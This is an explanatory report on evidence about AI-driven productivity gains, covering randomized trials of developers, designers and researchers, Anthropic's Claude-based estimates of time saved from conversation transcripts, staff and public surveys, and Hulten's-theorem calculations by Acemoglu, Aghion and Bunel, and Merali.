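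METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. Some developers didn't finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The two trials are also harder to compare because the pay, the projects and most of the people changed along with the AI.

Agents have made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer might start an agent on one task and spend the next half hour on another. Counting that half hour toward the first task overstates the developer's work on it, but counting none of it leaves out the time spent giving instructions and checking the result.

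METR thinks these problems probably make its estimates too low, and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than they were a year before. That seems right, given what the participants said about the tasks they held back. But we can't tell from the experiment how much faster they were. A trial that needs people to work without AI will get harder to run as AI gets better, and it will tend to leave out the people who gain most.

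### Trials of agents in 2026

One way around this is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a stronger model that Anthropic released in June 2026. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times or a time saving of 45%.

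The comparison leaves out any gain from using Opus 4.6 over working by hand. If Opus 4.6 also speeds people up on this task, the total effect of AI is larger than 1.8. However, this was a pilot with one task, and making a script faster suits AI unusually well because a program can measure every attempt.

Hua found almost no difference between models in ordinary programming. A US export control directive cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. This created a natural experiment because the developers didn't choose the change. Hua followed 297 of the affected developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. The share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

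This is weaker evidence against the stronger model than it looks. The projects had accepted about 93% of these developers' changes before Fable 5 came out, so the share had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% of those accepted had been approved by the same developer who wrote them, often within half an hour. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that anyone else found the code useful. Hua also found no rise in acceptance after five other model upgrades, some earlier and some later. Across six upgrades, developers who switched got 2.4% more changes accepted per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Better models may therefore have produced a moderate gain that the study couldn't detect, but a doubling of accepted changes right after an upgrade looks very unlikely.

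Anthropic's trial with social scientists is closer to a test of whole assignments, because a research project takes months and involves much more than code. The researchers with free access were more likely to use AI to clean data (34% versus 25% of the control group), analyze it (42% versus 35%) and check their results (39% versus 28%). They started more projects, but an automated grader rated the quality of their papers about the same as the control group's.

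Six months is a short time in academic publishing, so the extra projects may still become papers. The control group could also use AI, and 25% of them used it for data cleaning. The trial therefore measured the effect of free access, which is smaller than the effect of using AI compared with not using it. After the free period, 31% of the treated researchers paid for a subscription, against 14% of the control group. Those who paid evidently thought it was worth the money, although the developers in METR's trial also thought AI was helping them when it wasn't.

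The time saving was more ordinary in design work. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Figma Make, which turns written instructions into working prototypes. The researchers work at Figma, the design software company, but an outside firm ran the trial. The 50 designers and 50 product managers who took part all had to make the same three changes to a social media app. Among those who finished, people with the AI took about 20% less time. Product managers accounted for most of the saving. Designers showed no statistically significant saving overall and saved time only on the hardest task, an interactive comment panel.

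Counting only participants who finished weakens the random assignment. If the AI helped some slow participants finish, their times would raise the AI group's average and hide part of the benefit. If it led some slow participants to give up, the AI group's average time would be too low. With 25 people from each profession in each group, a few such cases could change the result.

AI agents don't always help, even with programming. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared developers at a robotics company with and without an agent on two days. Those with the agent didn't complete more tasks, work faster or produce better-functioning solutions. This surprised the researchers because a language model had handled key steps of the same tasks in their earlier tests. They think the developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor. The gap in code quality and readability narrowed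 by the second day, which fits that explanation, but the gap in functionality mostly remained.

The gain can also differ between parts of the same job. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people a human or an AI teammate and asked them to make advertisements. Those with an AI teammate made 50% more ads per person. Their ads had better text but no better images, and were more similar to one another.

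### How old the results are

Most of these trials tested models far weaker than those of late 2026. The table puts the main results in one unit, with the two that counted output converted on the assumption that people worked the same hours:

| Work | People | AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional writing, Noy and Zhang | 453 | ChatGPT, early 2023 | −40% |
| Customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 | An assistant older than ChatGPT | −13% |
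| Programming at three companies, Cui and colleagues | 4,867 | Code completion, 2022–2023 | −21% |
| Expert programming, Becker and colleagues | 16 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | +19% |
| Returning developers, Becker and colleagues | 10 | Tools of late 2025 | −18% |
| New developers, Becker and colleagues | 47 | Tools of late 2025 | −4% |
| Product design, Stewart and colleagues | 100 | Figma Make | −20% |

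These savings were modest when researchers measured them, but current savings may differ. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The table doesn't show steady improvement because the tasks and the people changed along with the models. An office worker writing a press release in 2023 had more to gain than an expert maintaining a million lines of code in 2025. Comparisons that hold the task constant are better evidence of progress, such as METR's pilot with two Claude models and the consulting and analysis trial that found an 8% cut in task time for each year of model progress. Their estimates of the pace differ, but both suggest that a trial from 2023 or 2025 understates what newer models can do on the same work.

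In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee a lot of time, so this result doesn't show how much time the models save.

### What a trial of short tasks leaves out

A trial usually ends when the participant hands in the work, but bad code can cause delays for years. Stewart and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues, who found that Cursor's agent sped up programming at first but lowered the quality of the code enough to slow later work. Timing only the original tasks would have missed that slowdown.

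People may also learn less when they use AI. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and averaged 50% on a quiz on the library, against 67% for the others, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Those who had AI explain things rather than do the work didn't have this problem. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents raised productivity but didn't improve users' understanding of their own code.

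Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the performance gap between more and less educated people, but the gap was still there when they later worked without it. Customer support workers, by contrast, seem to have learned from their assistant, so the benefit doesn't always disappear when people stop using AI. That probably depends on whether they still have to think through the work themselves.

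Trials also tend to leave the rest of the organization unchanged. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, gave half of 7,137 office workers an AI tool inside their usual programs for six months. Those given the tool spent less time on email, which they could change on their own, but not significantly less in meetings, which would have required their colleagues to change too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied AI adoption at more than 700 firms, without random assignment. Coding agents raised the amount of code written by 20–30%, depending on the measure, but finished software didn't increase significantly because people took longer to review the code. A firm that reorganized its reviews might get much more out of the same agents, as factories eventually got more out of electricity by reorganizing production.

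Finally, a time saving is hard to interpret if nobody would have done the task without AI. Suppose a researcher spends one hour supervising an agent while it makes a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. A trial would record a 95% saving. But if the researcher would never have spent 20 hours on the chart, using the agent took an hour of their time and saved none, and the benefit is whatever the chart is worth. Some of METR's developers said they took on different kinds of tasks once they had agents. This is one reason METR (2026) now asks people separately how much AI adds to their speed and to the value of their work.

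## How do the labs estimate time savings, and why are their figures higher?

Controlled trials are slow, and each covers only a few kinds of work. The labs have records of people using AI for nearly every kind of office work, but the records don't show how long the work would have taken without AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses Claude's guesses for those times. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%, a fivefold speedup, while most trials have found savings of 40% or less.

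### What Claude estimates

Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and gave Claude each anonymized transcript. It asked Claude to estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same tasks, given the right knowledge, background information and tools, and how many minutes the user had spent. For the second estimate, Anthropic told Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, and to allow time for reading, thinking and reviewing the answers. Anthropic then calculated the time saving from the two estimates.

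By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages without AI. Savings for most kinds of task fell between 50% and 95%. Claude estimated that developing a school curriculum would take 4.5 hours without AI, and users did it in 11 minutes, a saving of 96%. The saving for checking diagnostic images was only 20%, probably because experts already do it quickly.

### From a conversation to the national economy

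To get a national figure, Anthropic matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation, and took the median time estimates for each task. Claude then estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time. Programmers, for example, spend an estimated 23% of it writing and maintaining code. Anthropic weighted each occupation by its share of all US wages and added up the gains with Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the gain in each activity by the activity's share of spending:

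national gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of US wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

Natural logarithms (ln) turn proportional changes into numbers we can add. An 80% time saving makes a task five times as fast, so it counts as ln 5, or about 1.61. If programmers earned 1% of US wages, writing and maintaining code would account for 0.23% of all US wages, and an 80% saving on that work would raise national labor productivity by about 0.37%. Anthropic assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in its sample.

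The sum implied that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years, which would double the rate seen since 2019. Total factor productivity would grow about 1.1 points faster. The labor productivity figure is much smaller than 80% because most work doesn't appear in the conversations and the gain is spread over a decade. An 80% saving on tasks that make up 11% of US wages, with no gain on anything else, would give the same total over the decade.

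Anthropic made two large assumptions. The first, that everyone in the United States who could use AI for these tasks would do so within ten years, raises its estimate. In August 2026, only about 55% of workers said they used AI on the job at all, according to Census Bureau data in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* The second, that AI would stop improving, lowers the estimate and has already proved wrong. Anthropic described the figure as an exercise based on current use, not as a prediction.

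### Failed tasks and tasks that depend on each other

Anthropic (2026) revised the figure in January in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. This time it used a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. It made two adjustments.

The first adjustment was for failed tasks. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded, then multiplied the gain on each kind of task by its success rate. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 70% for tasks that needed less than a high school education and 66% for college-level tasks. On the API, it fell from about 60% for tasks of under an hour to 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

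The second adjustment was for tasks that depend on each other. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. Anthropic represented this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one task can replace another. The original method implicitly set it at 1. When it is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the productivity gain for the whole job.

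| Assumptions | Added growth, Claude.ai data (points a year) | Added growth, API data (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Counting failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, counting failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The programmer's job shows why the elasticity matters. Coding takes up 23% of the job. If AI cuts coding time by 80%, the original method gives a 45% rise in the programmer's output per hour. This assumes that five times as much code is worth having even if the programmer does no more testing or planning. With an elasticity of 0.5, Anthropic's formula gives a rise of 23%, equal to the gain from finishing the same mix of work sooner.

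Anthropic's adjustment for failure may be too small. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand or 12 minutes with AI, and AI succeeds two thirds of the time. If the user has to redo every failure by hand, the average time is 12 minutes plus a third of an hour, or 32 minutes. Anthropic's adjustment gives about 21 minutes. That adjustment makes more sense if people can tell in advance which parts of a task AI will get right, and so waste little time trying it on the rest.

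The national figure also depends on how Anthropic treats rare tasks. Its main estimate counts a task only if it appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. Lowering that cutoff to 15 would raise the estimate of added growth from 1.8 to about 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic chose the higher cutoff because it reproduced the November result, so the match between the two reports is not independent confirmation. The 5-point figure is hard to believe because a few conversations about a task are poor evidence that AI could speed it up everywhere. But the main estimate assumes no gain on rarer tasks, which is too pessimistic.

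For the models of late 2025, the lower figures in the table seem more realistic than 1.8 points, because AI sometimes fails and most jobs have parts that depend on each other. Even 0.6 points a year would raise recent US productivity growth by a third.

### What Anthropic's staff and other workers report

Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff and the American public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked both groups to compare how long suitable tasks take with AI and without it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time by at least 75%, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

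The two surveys also used different methods. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 from a panel that people join voluntarily, and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic did not weight the answers from its internal poll of 1,334 staff. The staff came from every department, but Anthropic employs far more programmers and researchers than a typical company, so some of the gap probably reflects different jobs.

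The public's answers are a reason to doubt Claude's estimate of 80%. About three quarters of the Americans who use AI at work reported a saving below 75%, even though the question was about tasks that suit AI.

This disagreement leads to very different growth forecasts. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into an economic model and calculated the growth in US output they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and answers about time savings contributed more to this gap than any others.

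### What OpenAI measures

Workers in OpenAI's enterprise survey reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because OpenAI measured the saving across a whole day, while Anthropic measured it on the tasks people brought to AI. If AI saves 80% of the time on those tasks, someone who saves 50 minutes a day is using it for work that would otherwise take about 63 minutes, or 13% of an eight-hour day. Both figures could still be too high.

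GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, measures the quality of AI's work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals in the same occupations compared AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the first models tested, won or tied about 48% of the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83%.

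A high score doesn't translate directly into a time saving, because someone still has to check whether each answer is good. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5 produced its answers about 90 times as fast as the human experts. When the researchers added the time an expert would need to review the answers and redo bad ones, the estimated speedup fell to between about 1.1 and 1.4 times, depending on whether the expert gave the model more than one attempt. That is a time saving of roughly 10–30%, in line with many of the trials. Newer models need fewer corrections, so the saving is probably larger now.

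### People bring AI the tasks it suits

A lawyer might have Claude draft a routine letter but write a difficult one without it. Claude's estimate of the time saved could be right for the routine letter, but Anthropic's national calculation applies the same saving to every instance of the task. Conversations also don't always correspond closely to the job tasks they are matched with. Anthropic points out that a conversation matched to the task of giving a lecture may not reduce the time a teacher spends lecturing.

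People also use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise do. METR (2026) tried Anthropic's method on 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, recorded in January 2026. The estimated speedups for the seven staff members ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. One of them reviewed eight pieces of finished work and judged that 3.5, counting one as half, would not have existed without AI. Those pieces accounted for about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI.

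The transcript method can greatly exaggerate the time saved because it counts work that people would not have done without AI. Suppose a programmer uses AI for two hours on work that would take ten hours by hand. The method records eight hours saved. But if the programmer would have done only 5.3 hours of that work without AI, the actual saving is 3.3 hours.

Transcripts show larger savings than trials, probably in large part because people choose which tasks to use AI for. In trials, researchers assign the tasks or decide at random when people may use AI. But people don't always choose well. The expert programmers in METR's 2025 trial were free to ignore AI, and having access to it still slowed them down.

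### Checking outside the chat goes unseen

Anthropic told Claude to count any time users spent applying its suggestions outside the conversation, if that time was directly relevant to the task. But Claude had no record of that time, so it had to guess. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had been unable to see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and reported the first results of a user survey it had launched in April.

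A modest amount of unseen work would close the gap with the trials. The average task takes 84 minutes without AI, or about 17 minutes with an 80% saving. If the user spends another 34 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to about 40%, which is what Noy and Zhang found for professional writing.

Checking matters even more when agents work for hours at a time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that nontechnical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees instead build tools to monitor the agents, which saves time but may let through mistakes that take up someone else's time later. Neither a transcript nor a survey of the original user would capture that later time.

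### Claude may misjudge the times

Anthropic compared Claude's time estimates for 1,000 software tasks with the times developers had recorded. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44. The developers' own advance estimates did only slightly better, at 0.50, though they knew the projects and Claude was given only a title and description for each task.

This shows that Claude can roughly tell long tasks from short ones, but its estimates could still be wrong on average, because doubling them all would leave the correlation unchanged. Anthropic found that Claude tended to guess too high, especially on short tasks, but too low on long ones.

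METR found a similar bias in a different model, GPT-5, which it used to estimate how long tasks would take without AI. It compared 34 of these estimates with its staff's. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were higher. Specialists may be faster than the generic experienced engineer its estimates were based on. The model also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.

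Errors this large could explain most of the gap if they all went in the same direction. If Claude estimates that a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with AI, the estimated saving is 80%. If the task would really take 30 minutes by hand, the saving is 60%, and if it would take 20 minutes, the saving is 40%. But some of the errors cancel out, so the average bias is probably smaller. Claude also estimates how long a competent professional would take, which understates the saving for beginners, who would take longer by hand. Anthropic did not check its estimates of the time spent with AI against recorded times.

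### Self-reports, newer models and more skill

Anthropic's 80% figure comes from a model's estimates, not from asking users how much time they saved, so overoptimistic users can't explain it. When METR asked several of its staff to estimate their own speedups for a few days, every answer was below the model's estimate from the transcripts, even though self-reports can be far too high, as they were in METR's 2025 trial.

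Self-reports are a more serious problem for OpenAI's enterprise survey and Anthropic's surveys of its staff. Anthropic's employees presumably want its products to succeed, and the wording of questions can add to any bias. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff had to say how AI had affected their productivity 12 months earlier. There was one answer for getting less done, one for no significant change, and several for getting more done. Few people could judge this accurately from memory, and the larger choice of positive answers may have encouraged staff to report a gain.

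The labs' high figures could still be right for people who have better models and know how to use them. But newer models don't explain much of the original gap between the estimates from transcripts and the results of trials. Developers in METR's follow-up trial used tools about as old as those in Anthropic's November study, and their estimated savings were still far below 80%. Some of that difference is due to tasks the developers kept out of the trial.

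Model improvements matter more for figures from the second half of 2026. METR's pilot found a gain between two Claude models, which makes large savings in the August 2026 survey more believable. Better models explain less of the difference between Anthropic's staff and the public, because the public could buy many of the same models. However, staff may also have had access to unreleased models, and many workers probably use free or older versions.

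Skill seems to vary a lot between users. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, though some of them may just have jobs that suit AI. In METR's small study, the person with the highest estimated speedup ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. That person may have been more skilled, but may also have used the extra agents for less valuable work.

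The best evidence that Anthropic's staff are faster comes from company records. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. These measures don't depend on anyone's guess about time saved. But more code isn't necessarily more useful software, and salespeople could have closed more deals because demand for Claude was growing quickly. People may also adopt new tools when they have more work to do.

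The staff's answers therefore probably reflect a real advantage and some optimism, in unknown proportions. METR suggests testing the transcript method alongside a randomized trial, which would show how far the estimates differ from measured savings for the same people. Anthropic is well placed to run such a trial because it has the transcripts and a workforce that uses AI heavily.

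## How do task savings add up to national output?

Anthropic used Hulten's theorem to turn its estimated time savings into a national growth rate. Other economists have applied the theorem to AI and estimated ten-year gains ranging from 0.7% to 20%. Part of that range comes from an arithmetic error in the largest estimate. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about how much of the economy's work AI will speed up.

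### Hulten's theorem

For small changes, the theorem weights each activity's gain by the activity's share of spending and adds up the results:

rise in national TFP ≈ sum over all activities of (spending on the activity ÷ GDP) × (rise in the activity's TFP)

Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, use the example of integrated circuits, a market of about $500 billion. If productivity in that market falls by 5%, the same circuits cost about 5% more to make, and the economy loses roughly $25 billion. A 5% improvement would free about $25 billion worth of labor and materials for other uses.

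Spending shares are the right weights because they measure how many resources an activity uses. In a competitive market, a dollar's worth of labor already produces about a dollar's worth of value wherever it is used, so moving the freed resources to one activity rather than another adds little to the gain.

Strictly, the weight is an activity's total sales divided by final spending (Mukoyama 2021, *Hulten's Theorem*). These weights can add up to more than 100% because some output is counted twice. Steel, for example, counts once when the steelmaker sells it and again in the price of a car. Estimates for AI mostly avoid this double counting by weighting each task by its pay, since an employer pays for an hour of work only once.

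### Where the theorem fails

The theorem is reliable only for small changes. Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of about 3% of US GDP, according to EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, so they have equal weight in the theorem. That is reasonable for a 1% change in productivity, but a country could manage without Walmart much more easily than without electricity. The economist Larry Summers, quoted by Elliott and Jackson, imagined economists calculating that losing 80% of a country's electricity could reduce output by only about 3%, because electricity is 4% of the economy. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) found that allowing for large changes almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

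When AI makes a task much cheaper, each further improvement can add less to national output. Suppose AI halves the cost of a task that takes up 4% of spending, saving 2% of spending. If people don't buy any more of the task, it now takes up only about 2%, so the next halving saves about 1%. Gains shrink in this way when other work depends on the task but can't easily be replaced by it.

The theorem also assumes that prices reflect costs. Suppose a company without serious competitors charges $200 for software that costs $100 to produce. Another $100 of labor there produces software worth $200, so if AI leads the company to expand, the economy gains more than the theorem implies. The economy gains less if AI draws workers into activities that are worth less than they cost, such as advertising that only takes customers from a rival.

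The theorem doesn't capture the gains from reorganizing production around a new technology. With electric power, those gains arrived about thirty years after the invention, according to *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024).

Aghion and Bunel therefore also estimated the gain without the theorem. Annual labor productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the wave of electrification after the First World War, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer and internet boom. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points. This method includes the gains from reorganization, but it attributes the whole increase in each period to one technology. It also assumes that AI will be about as important as electricity or computers, which is much of what we want to find out.

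### Acemoglu's 0.7%

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving there. In practice, this requires four inputs.

The first is the share of the economy's output that comes from exposed tasks, which he estimates at 19.9%. His estimate builds on work by Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, who counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes.

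The second is the share of exposed tasks that will be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu uses 23%, from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues. They estimated that, at the costs of the time, US firms would find AI worthwhile for only 23% of the vision tasks it could do.

The third input is the labor cost saved on those tasks, 27%. This is the average of the 40% time saving that Noy and Zhang found for writing and the 14% rise in output per hour in an early version of the customer support study. These are different units, but converting the 14% to a time saving of about 12% only lowers the average to 26%.

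The fourth input is labor's share of the cost of these tasks, 53.5%. A company that saves a quarter of an accountant's time still needs the same office and software, so its total costs fall by less than a quarter.

The product is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

This is a TFP rise of about 0.07 percentage points a year. People often quote 0.7% because the abstract of the paper's April 2024 version gave "no more than a 0.71% increase" (Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024). That version used a labor share of 57%.

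Acemoglu thought even 0.71% could be too high. The early trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because they have a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend on context and have no such measure. His adjustment for these harder tasks lowered the estimate to about 0.55%, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports.

Acemoglu's 27% looks low next to the definition of an exposed task, which requires a time saving of at least 50%. Using 50% would raise the result from 0.66% to 1.2%. His choice is reasonable, since the 27% comes from measurements and the 50% from judgments about what a model could do. But the 27% doesn't subtract what firms pay for AI, which matters little for an office worker's chatbot but could matter for agents that use a lot of computing power. Jones and Tonetti point out that if a firm switches to a machine as soon as it costs the same as a worker, the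 switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes later as the machine improves.

A rise in TFP eventually produces a larger rise in output per hour, because it makes new equipment and buildings more profitable, which leads firms to invest more. In the standard growth model, the long-run rise in output per hour is roughly the rise in TFP divided by labor's share of income. If that share is 60%, Acemoglu's 0.66% rise in TFP becomes a 1.1% rise in output per hour, which is still very small for a decade.

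### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table uses the comparison in MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows how Acemoglu's result changes if we replace only one input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
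|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 | |

The exposed share makes the most difference and is also the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's inputs. Their 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who used the abilities that occupations require to estimate the share of workers in highly exposed occupations. A lawyer can be in an exposed occupation and still spend much of the week on tasks AI doesn't speed up. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study doesn't measure a share of GDP but assume the GDP share would be similar.

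Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the second input. In using 23%, Acemoglu assumes that AI will be no cheaper in ten years than it was when Svanberg and colleagues did their study. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year. At that rate, about half of the vision tasks would be worth automating within a decade. If costs fell by 50% a year, about 80% would be. Both estimates still apply results from computer vision to all other uses of AI.

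The third input differs because Aghion and Bunel included a short programming exercise in which GitHub Copilot reduced the time taken by 56%. Acemoglu left it out because the task was too narrow. For customer support, Aghion and Bunel also used 25%, the gain after workers had used the assistant for a few months.

The formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest values they considered plausible and 1.24 with the highest. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, extended Acemoglu's method and got 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract quoted in himaginary's blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (2025). Acemoglu's estimate is therefore at the bottom of the range his own method can produce.

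### The trial behind the 20% forecast

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Ali Merali of Yale ran a randomized trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Some worked without AI and the others each used one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analyzing an experiment and making a project schedule. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

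With AI, base pay per minute rose by 81.3%, from $0.69 to $1.24, and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Almost all of the benefit came from analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the gain in pay per minute was small and could have been due to chance. Participants had only a basic chatbot, though, so this result is weak evidence about present-day agents.

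Giving people better models did not improve their work. On the analytical tasks, people with AI averaged about 4.35 out of 7 whichever model they used, while the best models working alone scored above 6. People improved the weaker models' answers but made the best models' answers worse. If this is typical, some of the gain from stronger models will appear only when people learn when not to change a model's answer.

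In the trial, the average time per task fell by only about two minutes from 27, a saving of 6–9% that was not statistically significant. The 81.3% is therefore not a rise in output per hour across all the work, which would require a saving of 45%, or 12 minutes. The 95% confidence interval rules out an average saving of much more than six minutes.

Both figures can be right because an average of pay rates gives great weight to a few very quick tasks. Suppose two $15 tasks take 30 minutes each without AI, so both pay $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 44. They now pay $1.50 and $0.34 a minute, an average of $0.92, which is 84% higher. But the total time falls from 60 minutes to 54, or 10%. Hulten's theorem weights work by its cost, so the change in total time is the relevant measure. That measure leaves out the improvement in quality, which also has some value.

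### Checking the 20%

Merali's projection starts from the 81.3% and assumes that better models will keep cutting task times by 8% a year. After five years, workers would be 1.813 ÷ 0.92⁵, or 2.75, times as productive as without AI, a rise of 175.1%. He uses this as the average for the decade and multiplies it by Acemoglu's exposed share and the earlier figure for labor's share:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or 19.9%

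The multiplication is correct, but the formula requires the share of cost saved, not the rise in productivity. Labor in exposed tasks makes up 19.9% × 57%, or 11.3%, of the economy's costs. Even if AI did all of this work for free, it could save only 11.3% of those costs.

Working 2.75 times as fast cuts the time by about 64%, so the saving is 0.199 × 0.64 × 0.57, or about 7%. The gain could be about 12% if people bought so much more of the cheaper work that its share of spending stayed the same, as in Anthropic's original calculation. The same inputs therefore give a gain of roughly 7–12% rather than 20%.

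Two of Merali's other choices roughly cancel out. Starting from the 81.3% makes the estimate too high because total time fell much less, while using the fifth year makes it too low because the gain over a decade depends on productivity at the end of it. Starting from the 9% saving in average time and following the trend for ten years gives a time saving of about 60% and a national gain of about 7–11%.

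The trend is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from almost no improvement to about 15% a year, and the trend is based on models released over less than three years. Merali also put people without AI at the start of the trend, so the 8% partly reflects the difference between having AI and not having it.

The projection also counts every exposed task, whereas Acemoglu counts only the 23% he estimates are worth automating. Merali leaves out this filter because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages, but a firm also has to pay to connect the AI to its records, train its staff and check the results. Applying Acemoglu's 23% lowers the gain to about 2%, and Aghion and Bunel's 50% gives about 4–6%. The 23% now looks too low for language models, but 100% would be right only if every firm used AI for every exposed task.

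### Which savings would produce 1%, 10% or 30%

We can combine the inputs other than time saved into one number, the labor cost of the tasks AI actually speeds up as a share of all costs in the economy. This share is 2.4% for Acemoglu and 17% for Aghion and Bunel. The table shows how large the share must be for a given gain in national output, if the economy keeps the same mix of tasks and AI costs nothing.

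| Time saving on those tasks | Share needed for 1% more output | Share needed for 10% more output | Share needed for 30% more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 45% | Impossible |
| 40% | 2.5% | 23% | 58% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 11% | 29% |

For example, a 40% time saving on 23% of costs reduces total costs by about 9%, so the same resources can produce 10% more.

Labor accounts for a little under 60% of costs in these estimates, so at the 40% saving from Noy and Zhang's writing trial, AI would have to speed up practically all paid work, including nursing and construction, to produce a 30% gain. At an 80% saving, it would have to speed up about half of paid work. Spread over ten years, a 30% gain is about 2.7% a year.

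The required shares are smaller if people buy much more of whatever AI makes cheaper. If spending on those tasks held steady, an 80% saving would need to apply to only 16% of costs, instead of 29%, to produce a 30% gain. With a 20% saving, the required share barely changes.

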